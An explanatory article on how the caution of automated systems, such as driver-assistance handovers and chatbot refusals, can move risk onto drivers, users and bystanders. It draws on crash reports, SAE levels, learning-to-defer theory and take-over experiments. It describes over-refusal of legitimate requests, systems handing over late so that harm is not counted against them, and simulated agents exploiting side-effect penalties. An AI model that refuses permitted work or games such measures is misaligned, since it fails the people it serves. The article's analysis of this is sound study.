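# When an AI system's caution moves risk onto people: disengagements, refusals and handovers

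## Disengaging, refusing and handing over

Engineers build most automated systems to give up a task when the system nears the limit of what it can do safely. For example, a driver-assistance function switches itself off, a driverless taxi halts in its lane, and a chatbot declines to answer. Someone then has to deal with what the system left undone, and the outcome depends on how well placed that person is to do it. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s, first in process plants and aircraft, and later in cars and language models.

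On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui, China, with its highway-assistance function on. According to a company statement reported by AFP (2025), the function detected an obstacle at a stretch of roadworks, issued a warning and handed control to the driver. Seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, killing the three students inside.

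A cautious act of this kind may move a hazard onto someone else rather than remove it. According to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, which used driving data released by Xiaomi, the SU7's driver took over within a second of the warning, steered 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31 per cent, compared with the 60 per cent typical of hard braking. An engineer told the outlet that a sudden turn at that speed is extremely dangerous. Lew (2025), in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*, reported that the function had issued alerts earlier in the drive because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel. None of this settles whether the software would have done better by keeping control, since it had also found the barrier late.

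### The cautious acts and the people who receive them

A disengagement occurs when the system or the human switches off an automated driving or flying function during use. A refusal occurs when a language model declines all or part of a request, and it is an over-refusal if the request was legitimate and deserved an answer. In a deferral, a model leaves a case to a human instead of answering it, as when a screening program passes an unclear scan to a radiologist. The vehicle's equivalent is stopping in place, in which the car brakes to a halt where it is.

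SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The term can make stopping sound safer than it is, since the car may stop on the hard shoulder or in the lane it was driving in, with traffic approaching from behind.

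A handover is the passing of a task, planned or sudden, from an automated system to a person, and the receiver is the person who has to deal with the situation afterwards. Some receivers are operators, such as pilots, control-room staff and drivers, whose role includes taking over. Others are users who wanted a service and did not get it, like the passenger in a stalled taxi or the person whose question a chatbot turned down. Others are bystanders, who never dealt with the system. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes involving Teslas that stood still in live lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public cannot tell whether the cars stopped out of caution or through a fault, though the danger to traffic coming up behind is much the same either way.

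A person can also take control from the system. In one Texas crash, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The takeover itself was the dangerous act, and this is a reason not to assume that a human at the controls is the safe default.

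### Who watches the road

Whether a driver can expect any warning depends on the level of automation. SAE International sorts driving systems into six levels, three of which matter for handovers. Systems at all three levels steer and control speed, but they differ in who watches the road and who acts as the fallback, meaning who deals with the situation when the system cannot go on.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | What the person has to do |
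|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver | Supervise throughout, and take over the whole task immediately whenever necessary |
| 3 | The system | A person who stays ready to drive | Respond to a take-over request; the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it |
| 4 | The system | The system | Nothing; the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition on its own |

A take-over request is a vehicle's signal for the driver to resume control. The "several seconds" apply only to Level 3. The SU7's function required the driver to hold the wheel and stay alert, so it fits Level 2, where the driver is supposed to have seen the barrier already.

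SAE International's levels of driving automation describe the role that a designer expects a person to fill, and SAE states explicitly that the role does not lapse when the person neglects it. Someone who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the fallback. This definition is sensible for engineers, because otherwise a car's level would change whenever its driver stopped paying attention. But it means that a system can hand over to the correct person, in the correct way, when that person is unfit to drive.

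At Level 4, caution can mean keeping control. The standard allows a Level 4 vehicle to delay a handover, even one the user has asked for, if giving up control would be dangerous. One of its examples is a convoy of vehicles travelling at high speed with small gaps between them. Human drivers may not be able to hold those gaps safely, so the system moves the car out of the convoy before handing over.

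### Four ways to be worse placed than the machine

The most obvious disadvantage is too little time. The time budget is the time between the take-over request and the vehicle reaching the hazard, and the take-over time is how long the person needs to resume control. If the take-over time exceeds the time budget, the person's ability hardly matters. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, describes a test on real roads in which people who were rummaging in a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds on average to take over, compared with roughly 3 to 3.6 seconds for people who had not turned round. At the SU7's speed of about 32 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 164 metres in 5.1 seconds.

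A driver can respond quickly and still respond badly. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 studies and found that researchers usually stop timing the response at the first deliberate manoeuvre, most often when the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of its travel. A driver who swerves the wrong way after one second scores well on that measure, so the same studies also record measures such as how close the car came to the obstacle and how hard it braked.

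A driver who has to take over in a hurry often doesn't understand the situation. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that operators in manually controlled factories may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A driver who looks up from a screen has to work out in seconds which lane is closed and what is alongside the car.

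Operators' skills can also fade. An operator who used to move a process smoothly to a new setting may, after months of only watching, overshoot the target, correct, and set the process swinging around it.

The person may also lack tools or information that the system had. Bainbridge worried about operators who learn to work from computer-generated displays and then lose those displays in an emergency. A more ordinary example is the SU7's manual, which lists construction materials among the things that the collision warning may not detect. An engineer told KrASIA that most drivers do not recall such lists.

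### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation tends to produce these disadvantages. Her paper is still the starting point for the subject.

Her argument begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator by automating whatever can be specified. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody could work out how to automate, and these tend to be the hard ones. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

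Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant installed it to decide faster and use more data than a person can. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for the drift. The trend then becomes visible only when it is beyond control, which is when the operator has to take over.

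Taking over is harder still, because by then something is wrong with the process and it needs unusual actions. Bainbridge reasoned that the operator should therefore be more skilled than average and less heavily loaded, but automation makes both less likely. Manual skills decay without use. Operators develop knowledge of how the plant behaves by applying it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

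Much of this is reasoning from other people's experiments, with process plants as the main case, but some of the experiments she cited found that automation helped. In a complex cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot. Pilots in another study reported planning further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of case studies, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable while her ironies remained, but it relied on published or reported cases and could not establish precisely how widespread the ironies were.

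The argument is also strongest for operators who once did the whole job, such as airline pilots. Most users of driver assistance still drive by hand part of the time, so their skill should fade more slowly. A motorist who comes upon a stationary car has lost no practice but has too little time to react. Someone whose request a language model refuses may never have had the skill, which is often why they asked.

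### Why designers choose caution anyway

A system near its limit may be about to fail. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 3 car whose radar has failed, so it can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The car should not continue the trip on its own just to spare its occupant trouble, so it slows, issues a take-over request and keeps going for several seconds while the person gets ready. In another example, a traffic-jam function meets a crash scene it was not designed for, and the driver, who can handle it better and has enough notice, takes over and steers round it.

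Bainbridge also supported automatic caution, writing that a system should shut itself down where this can be done simply and cheaply. Where it can't, as with an aircraft in flight, she thought the right response depends on how quickly the process can fail. If it can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual action is enough. If it can fail within seconds, as a pressurised-water reactor can, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Between these extremes, thoroughly rehearsed manual responses can give operators more time. On her account, a handover is suitable when trouble develops slowly and people are prepared. She described humans as impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, but thought them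 less effective when they are.

The same reasoning applies to refusals and deferrals. A chatbot that declines a question spares the user the wrong answer it would have given, and the user loses little if they can reach someone who knows better. They lose more when there is nobody else to ask, or no time to find someone.

### Whose harm gets counted

System-attributed risk is the harm that people count against a system because it was in control or gave the answer. Net risk is the expected harm to everyone affected, whoever was in control, compared with a stated alternative policy. The same action often lowers both, as when a car pulls onto the shoulder because its sensors have failed. But a handover can lower system-attributed risk more than it lowers net risk. For example, if a driving function switched itself off one second before every collision, no collisions would be attributed to it,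 even though it had prevented none.

*“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* (刘, 2026), a newspaper report, describes driver-assistance functions disengaging a second before impact as common in recent crashes, though it gives no count. The phrase 临危甩锅 in its title means roughly "dumping the blame at the moment of danger". The timing need not be a deliberate trick, because a function that detects an obstacle too late to avoid it will also disengage too late to help the driver. But because a Level 2 driver is responsible throughout, these disengagements left liability unclear.

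On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that narrows the gap. If a vehicle defect and a driver's fault together cause damage, the victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller, and courts can order whoever holds the vehicle's data to produce complete event records. The claimant still has to prove a defect, and a late handover does not automatically count as one. The opinion changes who pays, but its effect on road safety depends on how manufacturers respond.

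Net risk also has to be measured against a "stated alternative", and in the SU7 crash the result depends heavily on which alternative is chosen. Compared with carrying on at 116 km/h without a warning, the handover probably helped a little. Alternatively, the car could have braked as hard as possible from the moment of the warning. A car on a dry road can lose roughly 8 metres per second of speed each second, so two seconds of full braking would have slowed it to about 58 km/h. In a 2024 Chinese insurance-industry test of an SU7 in a similar off-centre impact at 64 km/h, the dummies were unharmed; at 97 km/h the car carries about 2.3 times as much energy. A third policy would have slowed the car to 60 km/h at the start of the roadworks, giving the software and driver nearly twice as long over the same stretch of road. Both alternatives have drawbacks. For example, a function that brakes hard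 for every doubtful shape will sometimes brake for nothing, making the people in the cars behind the receivers of the risk.

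## When a handover lowers total harm: the theory

A handover lowers total harm when the receiver is less likely to fail than the system, and the difference is larger than any risk the transfer itself adds. Engineers worked out a simple version of this comparison in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. Computer scientists later extended it to include human mistakes. Most of their models still leave out how much time the person has to respond, though a driver may have only two seconds' warning.

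### A fixed cost for abstaining

C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1957 and analysed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's character reader can either name the letter in front of it or reject it, which means a rescan or a look by a person. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and a rejection costs a fixed amount t somewhere in between. If the machine's best guess has probability m of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − m. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

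1 − m > t, which is the same as m < 1 − t.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-label example in which the penalty for abstaining is 0.2. The machine should answer "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answer "negative" if it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of each threshold.

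*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that when the penalty for abstaining is above a certain limit, answering every time gives a lower total penalty. With two labels, that limit is half the penalty for a wrong answer, because the better guess is right at least half the time.

Chow also calculated that an extra rejection near the threshold prevents only t errors on average, because the machine would have read most of those letters correctly. If t is 0.2, it takes five more rejections to prevent one error, and if t is 0.02, it takes fifty. So the first rejections prevent the most errors, and a system tuned to make almost no mistakes will hand over many cases it would have got right.

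The threshold also depends on what is at stake. *Removable Defects* (2026), which applies Chow's rule to systems that can act or escalate, argues that the threshold is an economic quantity and that designers must be able to change it. If an error becomes ten times as harmful while escalating still takes ten minutes of a clerk's time, the system should escalate much more readily. This reasoning is sound for a clerk who always reads the letter correctly, but it needs changing for one who makes mistakes.

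### Adding the human's mistakes

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced Chow's fixed cost with the human's actual loss on each case. They called this "learning to defer". If s is 1 for a case that the model passes on and 0 for a case that it answers, training minimises the sum, over all cases, of

(1 − s) × the model's loss + s × the human's loss.

Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on the unpigmented kind. With a fixed penalty for abstaining, the model passes these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising unpigmented melanoma, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. They also proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the human's loss is the same on every case, so Chow's rule is the special case in which the human is equally reliable throughout.

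*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for this setting when every mistake counts equally. The model should defer when the human is at least as likely as the model to be right on a case. A model that is 70 per cent likely to be right should still answer if the human is 65 per cent likely to be right. If the model is 90 per cent likely to be right and the human 95 per cent, it should defer. Low confidence alone is therefore not a reason to hand over. Designers can add a penalty for using the human's time, which makes the model defer slightly less often.

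The human's strengths also affect what the model should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and a human who classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained alone on both groups fits neither. If training takes the human into account, the model can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the human.

Madras and colleagues simulated three kinds of human decision-maker, one accurate, one biased and one inconsistent. They found that models able to defer to them could greatly improve the accuracy or fairness of the whole system, even when the human was flawed. The humans' decisions were partly artificial, however, because real decision data were hard to obtain and evaluate.

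Once the human can make mistakes, higher stakes justify less caution than Chow's rule suggests. Let p be the system's chance of failing, q the human's chance of failing, L the harm from a failure by either of them, and c the cost of the human's time. Handing over is better when pL > qL + c, or

p > q + c/L.

Chow's rule amounts to setting q to zero, so as L grows, the threshold falls towards zero and the system should hand over at the slightest doubt. With a fallible human, the threshold falls only as far as q. If a surprised driver fails 30 per cent of the time, a system with a 20 per cent chance of failing should not hand over to that driver, however terrible a crash would be, because the driver is more likely to crash and the crash would be just as bad.

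### A human who never changes

Both approaches assume that the human's error does not depend on when or how often the system hands over a case. Chow assigns the same penalty to every rejection. Madras and colleagues treat the human as "a fixed, unknown black-box", and Mozannar and Sontag draw the human's answer from a single distribution for each kind of case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) still defines an expert as "a fixed predictor". All of these models allow the human to be better at some cases than at others, but they leave out that the same person may do well on a case with ten seconds to think and badly with one second.

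The assumption is reasonable, though only approximate, for a specialist who works through a queue of scans at their own pace. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. The paper derives a rule in which the human's chance of being right varies with time, so the model should keep some scans at eleven o'clock that it would have handed to the radiologist at eight.

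How often the system hands over also affects total harm. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out that each deferral adds to the human's workload and so changes how well that person will handle later cases. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. Too few handovers can also make people perform worse, as when Bainbridge's operators lost their skill because they rarely had to act. A single error rate can't represent a person who performs worse with either too much work or too little. Researchers have since built algorithms for tired and changing experts, and driving-simulator experiments measure the effect of short notice more directly.

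### The total-harm formula

A fuller objective counts everyone who might be hurt:

**Expected harm = harm when the system acts + harm when the receiver acts, given the time left and the receiver's state + harm to bystanders from the transfer.**

The receiver's state covers the person's awareness, skill and equipment. The bystander term covers harm that the transfer causes whether or not the receiver copes, such as when a car slows abruptly during a handover and the car behind hits it.

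For a single situation, let p be the chance that the system causes harm if it keeps control. Let q(τ, s) be the chance that the receiver does, with τ seconds left and in state s, and let b be the chance that the transfer hurts a bystander. If all harms are equally severe, handing over beats keeping control when

q(τ, s) + b < p.

System-attributed risk includes only the first term of the formula, so a designer who minimises only that risk would have the system hand over whenever p is above zero.

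Control engineers use similar comparisons. The rule in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) compares the expected future penalties of autonomous and human control, including a penalty for switching. It also accounts for how likely the human is to override the robot. If human control offers only a small advantage, the robot keeps control because the advantage does not outweigh the disruption of a transfer.

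### A worked example

In an invented example, a system deals with 1,000 situations and causes 20 harms, 12 of them in the hardest 100 situations. Its designers then make it hand over those 100. Harms under its control fall from 20 to 8, so system-attributed risk falls by 60 per cent, but the change in total harm depends on how well the receiver handles the 100 situations.

| Policy | Harms under the system | Harms under the receiver | Total |
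|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hand over the hardest 100 to prepared people, who fail 5% of the time | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Hand over the hardest 100 to surprised people, who fail 30% of the time | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Warn earlier and hand over 150, with a 5% failure rate | about 7.5 | 7.5 | about 15 |

The handovers prevent 7 harms if receivers are prepared and add 18 if they are surprised, although the system's own record looks equally good in both cases. The handovers break even when receivers fail 12 per cent of the time, because the system would have caused 12 harms in those 100 situations. With a mix of receivers, the policy helps as long as fewer than 28 per cent are surprised.

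The receivers' break-even failure rate depends on how well the system picks out its difficult cases. If it handed over 100 situations at random, it would avoid only about 2 harms of its own, so receivers would have to fail less than 2 per cent of the time for total harm to fall. If it picks out difficult cases well, handovers can reduce harm even when receivers are much less reliable than that. Harm to bystanders also counts. If one handover in fifty hurts a bystander, that adds 2 harms per 100 handovers and lowers the break-even rate from 12 to 10 per cent.

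The earlier warning means handing over 50 extra situations, nearly all of which the system would have handled correctly. These extra handovers add about 2 harms on balance, raising the total from 13 to about 15. But the total of 13 depends on people being prepared, and an early warning may be the only way to prepare them. If the realistic alternative is a late warning to surprised people, the early warning results in about 15 harms instead of 38.

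False alarms can cancel this advantage. If drivers come to expect a third of warnings to be needless, they may respond more slowly to all of them. Once the drivers' failure rate rises above about 8 per cent, the early-warning policy does worse than never handing over.

### Handing over before confidence collapses

The receiver has the least time to respond just before things go wrong, which is also when the system is usually most likely to fail and a handover seems most natural. According to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), the timing of the take-over request determines how long the receiver has before the system disengages. A designer who sets the system's confidence threshold for handing over is therefore also partly choosing how often the receiver will fail.

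Suppose a car's sensors pick up an unclear object eight seconds ahead, and the software estimates a probability p that it won't be able to cope. By two seconds ahead, the sensors will have settled the question. Suppose also that a driver fails 5 per cent of the time with eight seconds' notice and 30 per cent with two. Handing over immediately carries a 5 per cent risk. Waiting, and handing over only if the software turns out to be unable to cope, carries a risk of 30 per cent multiplied by p. The two are equal when

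p = 5/30, or about 17 per cent.

Above that level the car should hand over at once, even though the software may still have an 83 per cent chance of managing on its own. If p is 50 per cent, waiting for certainty raises the risk from 5 to 15 per cent.

Waiting is better when p is below 17 per cent. At 10 per cent, for example, an immediate handover carries a 5 per cent risk and waiting carries a 3 per cent risk, because nine times out of ten the driver will not have to do anything. The driver is already safer than the software at that point, so comparing the two at a single moment would lead the car to hand over too soon. A full rule must also compare handing over now with handing over later.

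The same trade-off applies to each second of waiting. If one doubt in ten clears up each second and the driver has a 5 per cent chance of failing, waiting one more second avoids about half a percentage point of risk. The car should hand over once another second's delay would raise the driver's failure rate by more than that. For a driver who has turned round to reach into the back seat, that failure rate probably climbs steeply well before the last two seconds.

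All of this depends on the receiver performing worse the later the handover comes. A radiologist who can read an unclear scan just as well tomorrow loses nothing if the software first runs another analysis. In that case, the system should gather all the information it can and hand over only the cases that remain unclear.

There is also a point after which a handover no longer helps. With two seconds left, if the software has a 25 per cent chance of failing and the driver a 30 per cent chance, the software should keep control even though its confidence has dropped. A system can guard against an unresponsive receiver by limiting how long it waits for a response. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes strategies such as H(5)A, in which a software agent gives a human up to five units of time to decide, then decides itself if the human has not. The best time limits are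 the ones with the highest expected utility. Such a strategy works only if the system can still do something useful when the time runs out.

### Why doing nothing is not a safe default

Research on side effects shows when a system can avoid doing damage by switching off, and when it can't. This research aims to train an agent to complete a task without disrupting its surroundings, for example to cross a room without breaking a vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a penalty, subtracted from the agent's reward, that grows with the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state.

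One possible baseline is the "inaction baseline", the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Another is the "stepwise inaction baseline", the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. For both, doing nothing has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

These baselines are designed, with good reason, to avoid penalising the agent for changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. With two of the three penalties they tested, an agent that compared the world with its starting state took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. Agents using either inaction baseline left it on the belt.

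With the inaction baseline, some agents in another simulated environment collected a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to be broken, because it would have broken if they had done nothing. The stepwise version of the baseline removed the incentive to put the vase back.

But the stepwise version fails for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving such a car would not be penalised for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Worse, an agent that lets go of the wheel ends up exactly in the baseline state, so its side-effect penalty is zero. Unless the task reward separately discourages crashing, the agent has no reason to avoid it.

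Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish tasks that need continuous control from those that don't. A cleaning robot can usually stop safely, but a car on a highway can't. Returning to the starting state isn't always safe either, because an agent may take over from a human when the car is already moving. Similarly, a software agent asked to move a hospital's records to a new server can safely decline before it starts, but if it stops halfway, staff may find the records split between two servers.

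Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for driving, but add that it is hard to define such a baseline in a way that works for every task. Lindner and colleagues note that experts could design a safe policy by hand, but that this takes time and is not always feasible. They considered safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Engineers do design fallbacks by hand for particular vehicles, such as a controlled stop in a minimal risk condition. Such a stop is a third option besides carrying on and handing over, and its risks depend on where the car stops.

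### The missing failure rates

None of these formulas gives the rate at which receivers fail. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect faults. Its method requires the rates at which both the human and the automation miss faults and raise false alarms, the probability of a fault, and the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions. For a handover, the human's rates also have to match the conditions of the transfer, because a driver's record over an ordinary year is a poor guide to how that driver will perform three seconds after looking up from a phone.

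Even the newer models of experts whose performance changes rely on simulation. Mou and colleagues tested theirs on simulated experts, some with accuracy curves taken from real image annotators, and Zhang and colleagues generated human performance from assumed fatigue curves. Such simulations can show that a method adapts when people tire, but they can't show how many surprised drivers will steer into the wrong lane.

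Failure rates estimated from small samples of real use are imprecise. If 1 receiver in a sample of 20 fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent. In the worked example, handing over would prevent more than half of all harms at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would cause more harm than never handing over.

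## Experiments on people who take over

Most of the evidence on how people cope with a handover comes from driving simulators, where researchers can safely stage the same emergency for dozens of drivers and record what each one does. In other experiments, researchers give people patient records, wildlife photographs or pictures of galaxies that software has left unclassified. A few hospital studies have followed doctors who went back to working without an AI tool.

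### A simulator drive, step by step

*Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical experiment at Nord University in Norway. Thirty licensed drivers aged 23 to 38 each used a simulator with three large screens, a steering wheel that pushed back, and pads that imitated road vibration. After the driver switched on the automation, the simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 110 km/h. Drivers had to keep their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, and could not take over until the car prompted them to.

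Many experimenters give drivers a secondary task, such as reading, watching a film or texting, while the car drives itself. The task simulates what people would do in a real Level 3 car. It also lets the experimenter control where the driver's eyes and hands are when the takeover request comes.

In the Norwegian study, the car requested a take-over with a sound and a message on the display, and drivers had five seconds to take over. Usually they then only had to join or leave the motorway at a junction. On the last run, however, two crashed cars stood in the lane on a bend, where drivers could see no further than 150 metres. A car at 110 km/h covers that distance in about five seconds, so drivers received the request and first saw the wreck at almost the same moment. Each driver met the crash only once, because a second one would have been less surprising.

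Karimi and colleagues recorded how long each driver took to resume control. To judge the quality of the response, they recorded the car's strongest acceleration in any direction and the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if nothing changed. A lower minimum means the driver came closer to crashing.

The experiment compared three ways of switching off the automation: the pedals, the steering wheel and a dedicated button. In the emergency, drivers who used the pedals generally responded faster and more safely. Those who had to press the button took longest and came closest to a collision, perhaps because pressing a button doesn't slow the car. Only ten drivers tried each method in the emergency, which is enough to reveal a large difference in how people brake but far too few to estimate how often they would crash.

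### What 129 studies found

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average take-over times, one for each experimental condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of the range comes from experimental design. Drivers took 0.87 seconds in an experiment where they only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and nearly 20 seconds in one where the car counted down from 60 seconds.

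Because the experiments differed so much, Zhang and colleagues analysed them in three ways. In a within-study analysis, they compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone, and averaged the differences. This method can show cause and effect because everything else in the experiment stayed the same, but each comparison drew on only 4 to 17 studies. In a between-study analysis, they looked for correlations across all the experiments. This used far more data, but the effect of one feature could be mistaken for that of another that tends to accompany it. They also used a mixed-effects model to estimate the effects of several features at once, while allowing for differences between studies in how quickly people generally took over.

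| Condition | Average difference within studies | Correlation across studies | Difference in the mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time before the hazard | +1.35 s | 0.53 | +1.28 s (low rather than high urgency) |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | 0.30 | +0.56 s |
| Visual task | +0.29 s (hands free) | 0.13 | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s | 0.08 | +0.43 s |
| Request with sound | −1.41 s (compared with a visual signal only) | 0.12 | −0.51 s |
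| Second take-over in the experiment | −1.00 s | not tested | not tested |

A positive number means a slower response. The methods agree on most rows, but they disagree on sound, so one method would not have been enough. Adding a sound made drivers faster within experiments, but when different experiments were compared, responses to requests with sound were slightly slower, probably because researchers studying Level 3 cars tend both to use sound and to give drivers more time.

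The time available had the largest effect on take-over time, and drivers who had more time took longer. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average take-over times of 1.14 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds, and 3.04 seconds with a budget of 7. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before taking the wheel. Take-over time therefore reflects how hurried people feel as well as how fast they can move, so an average of 2.72 seconds does not show how much time they need.

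Holding a phone or tablet delayed drivers' take-overs by more than a second, while a visual task that left the hands free delayed them by about a third of a second. Zhang and colleagues point to another experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent take-over is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

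Practice also made a large difference, with drivers responding a full second faster the second time. They responded about half a second faster when they could see a request coming, and 0.58 seconds faster when given a request than when left to notice the problem themselves. The advantage of sound or vibration over a purely visual signal was larger, but that estimate came from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even in comparisons of people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over early or paying less attention to the secondary task.

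Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis later pooled 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving, in a review summarised by NRSO, a road-safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. They estimated that an alert shortens take-over time by 64.7 per cent and a head-up display by 14.8 per cent, while each extra second of time budget lengthens it by 1.8 per cent. They also found that drivers respond faster in heavier traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a half-second delay. Both effects are plausible, since traffic can keep drivers alert but also give them more to check before acting. Which effect is stronger may depend on the experiment.

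### Why the spread matters for the slowest drivers

Whether a driver crashes depends on that driver's own take-over time, which may be much longer than the average. Among the 397 conditions with enough data, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 (out of a maximum of 1) between the average take-over time and the standard deviation, which measures how widely drivers differ. So a condition that slows the average driver usually also widens the differences between drivers, and the slowest drivers are slowed by much more than the average suggests.

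Suppose, as an invented example, that alert drivers take over in 2.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds, and that their times follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of slow responses. About 1 driver in 1,100 would need more than 7 seconds. If using a phone raised the average to 3.5 seconds but left the standard deviation unchanged, about 1 in 480 would need that long. If the standard deviation also rose to 1.6 seconds, about 1 in 28 would. Most of the added danger comes from the wider spread, which a researcher who reported only the averages would miss.

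The slowest take-overs are probably slower than the published figures imply. Some participants never responded before the simulated collision, so they had no take-over time and experimenters left them out of the average. Zhang and colleagues add that real accidents may involve extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. For these reasons they warn against using their results to estimate the likelihood of a crash or to set a safe time budget.

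### Why a fast response can be a poor one

A driver under pressure can respond sooner to a takeover request by skipping steps before steering, such as checking whether the next lane is free. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers who had little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered violently.

Sekadakis and Yannis found the same pattern across studies. Shorter take-over times went with stronger acceleration and braking, more weaving within the lane and a moderate increase in crash rates. A more urgent hazard makes drivers respond faster and is also harder to escape, so quick responses and crashes will occur together even if responding quickly helps.

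A slower response can also leave the driver with more time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, lists a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues with drivers travelling at 120 km/h. With a time budget of 5 seconds, drivers took over after 2.10 seconds on average and had 2.90 seconds, or about 97 metres, left before the hazard. With a budget of 7 seconds, they took over after 2.89 seconds and had 4.11 seconds, or about 137 metres, left. The shorter budget gave drivers less room to brake or change lanes, even though it looks better when only take-over times are compared.

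Researchers disagree about how long the time budget should be. Seven seconds became a common choice after Gold and colleagues' 2013 experiment, although they noted that drivers with seven seconds had a poor grasp of the situation. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Part of the disagreement comes from the experimenters' different aims. A study that aimed for both safety and efficiency found 10 seconds acceptable, while another that asked older people how they felt found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

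How much warning drivers need also depends on vehicle speed. In one experiment, seven seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h. A request that comes too early can look like a false alarm, and very long warning times make traffic less efficient.

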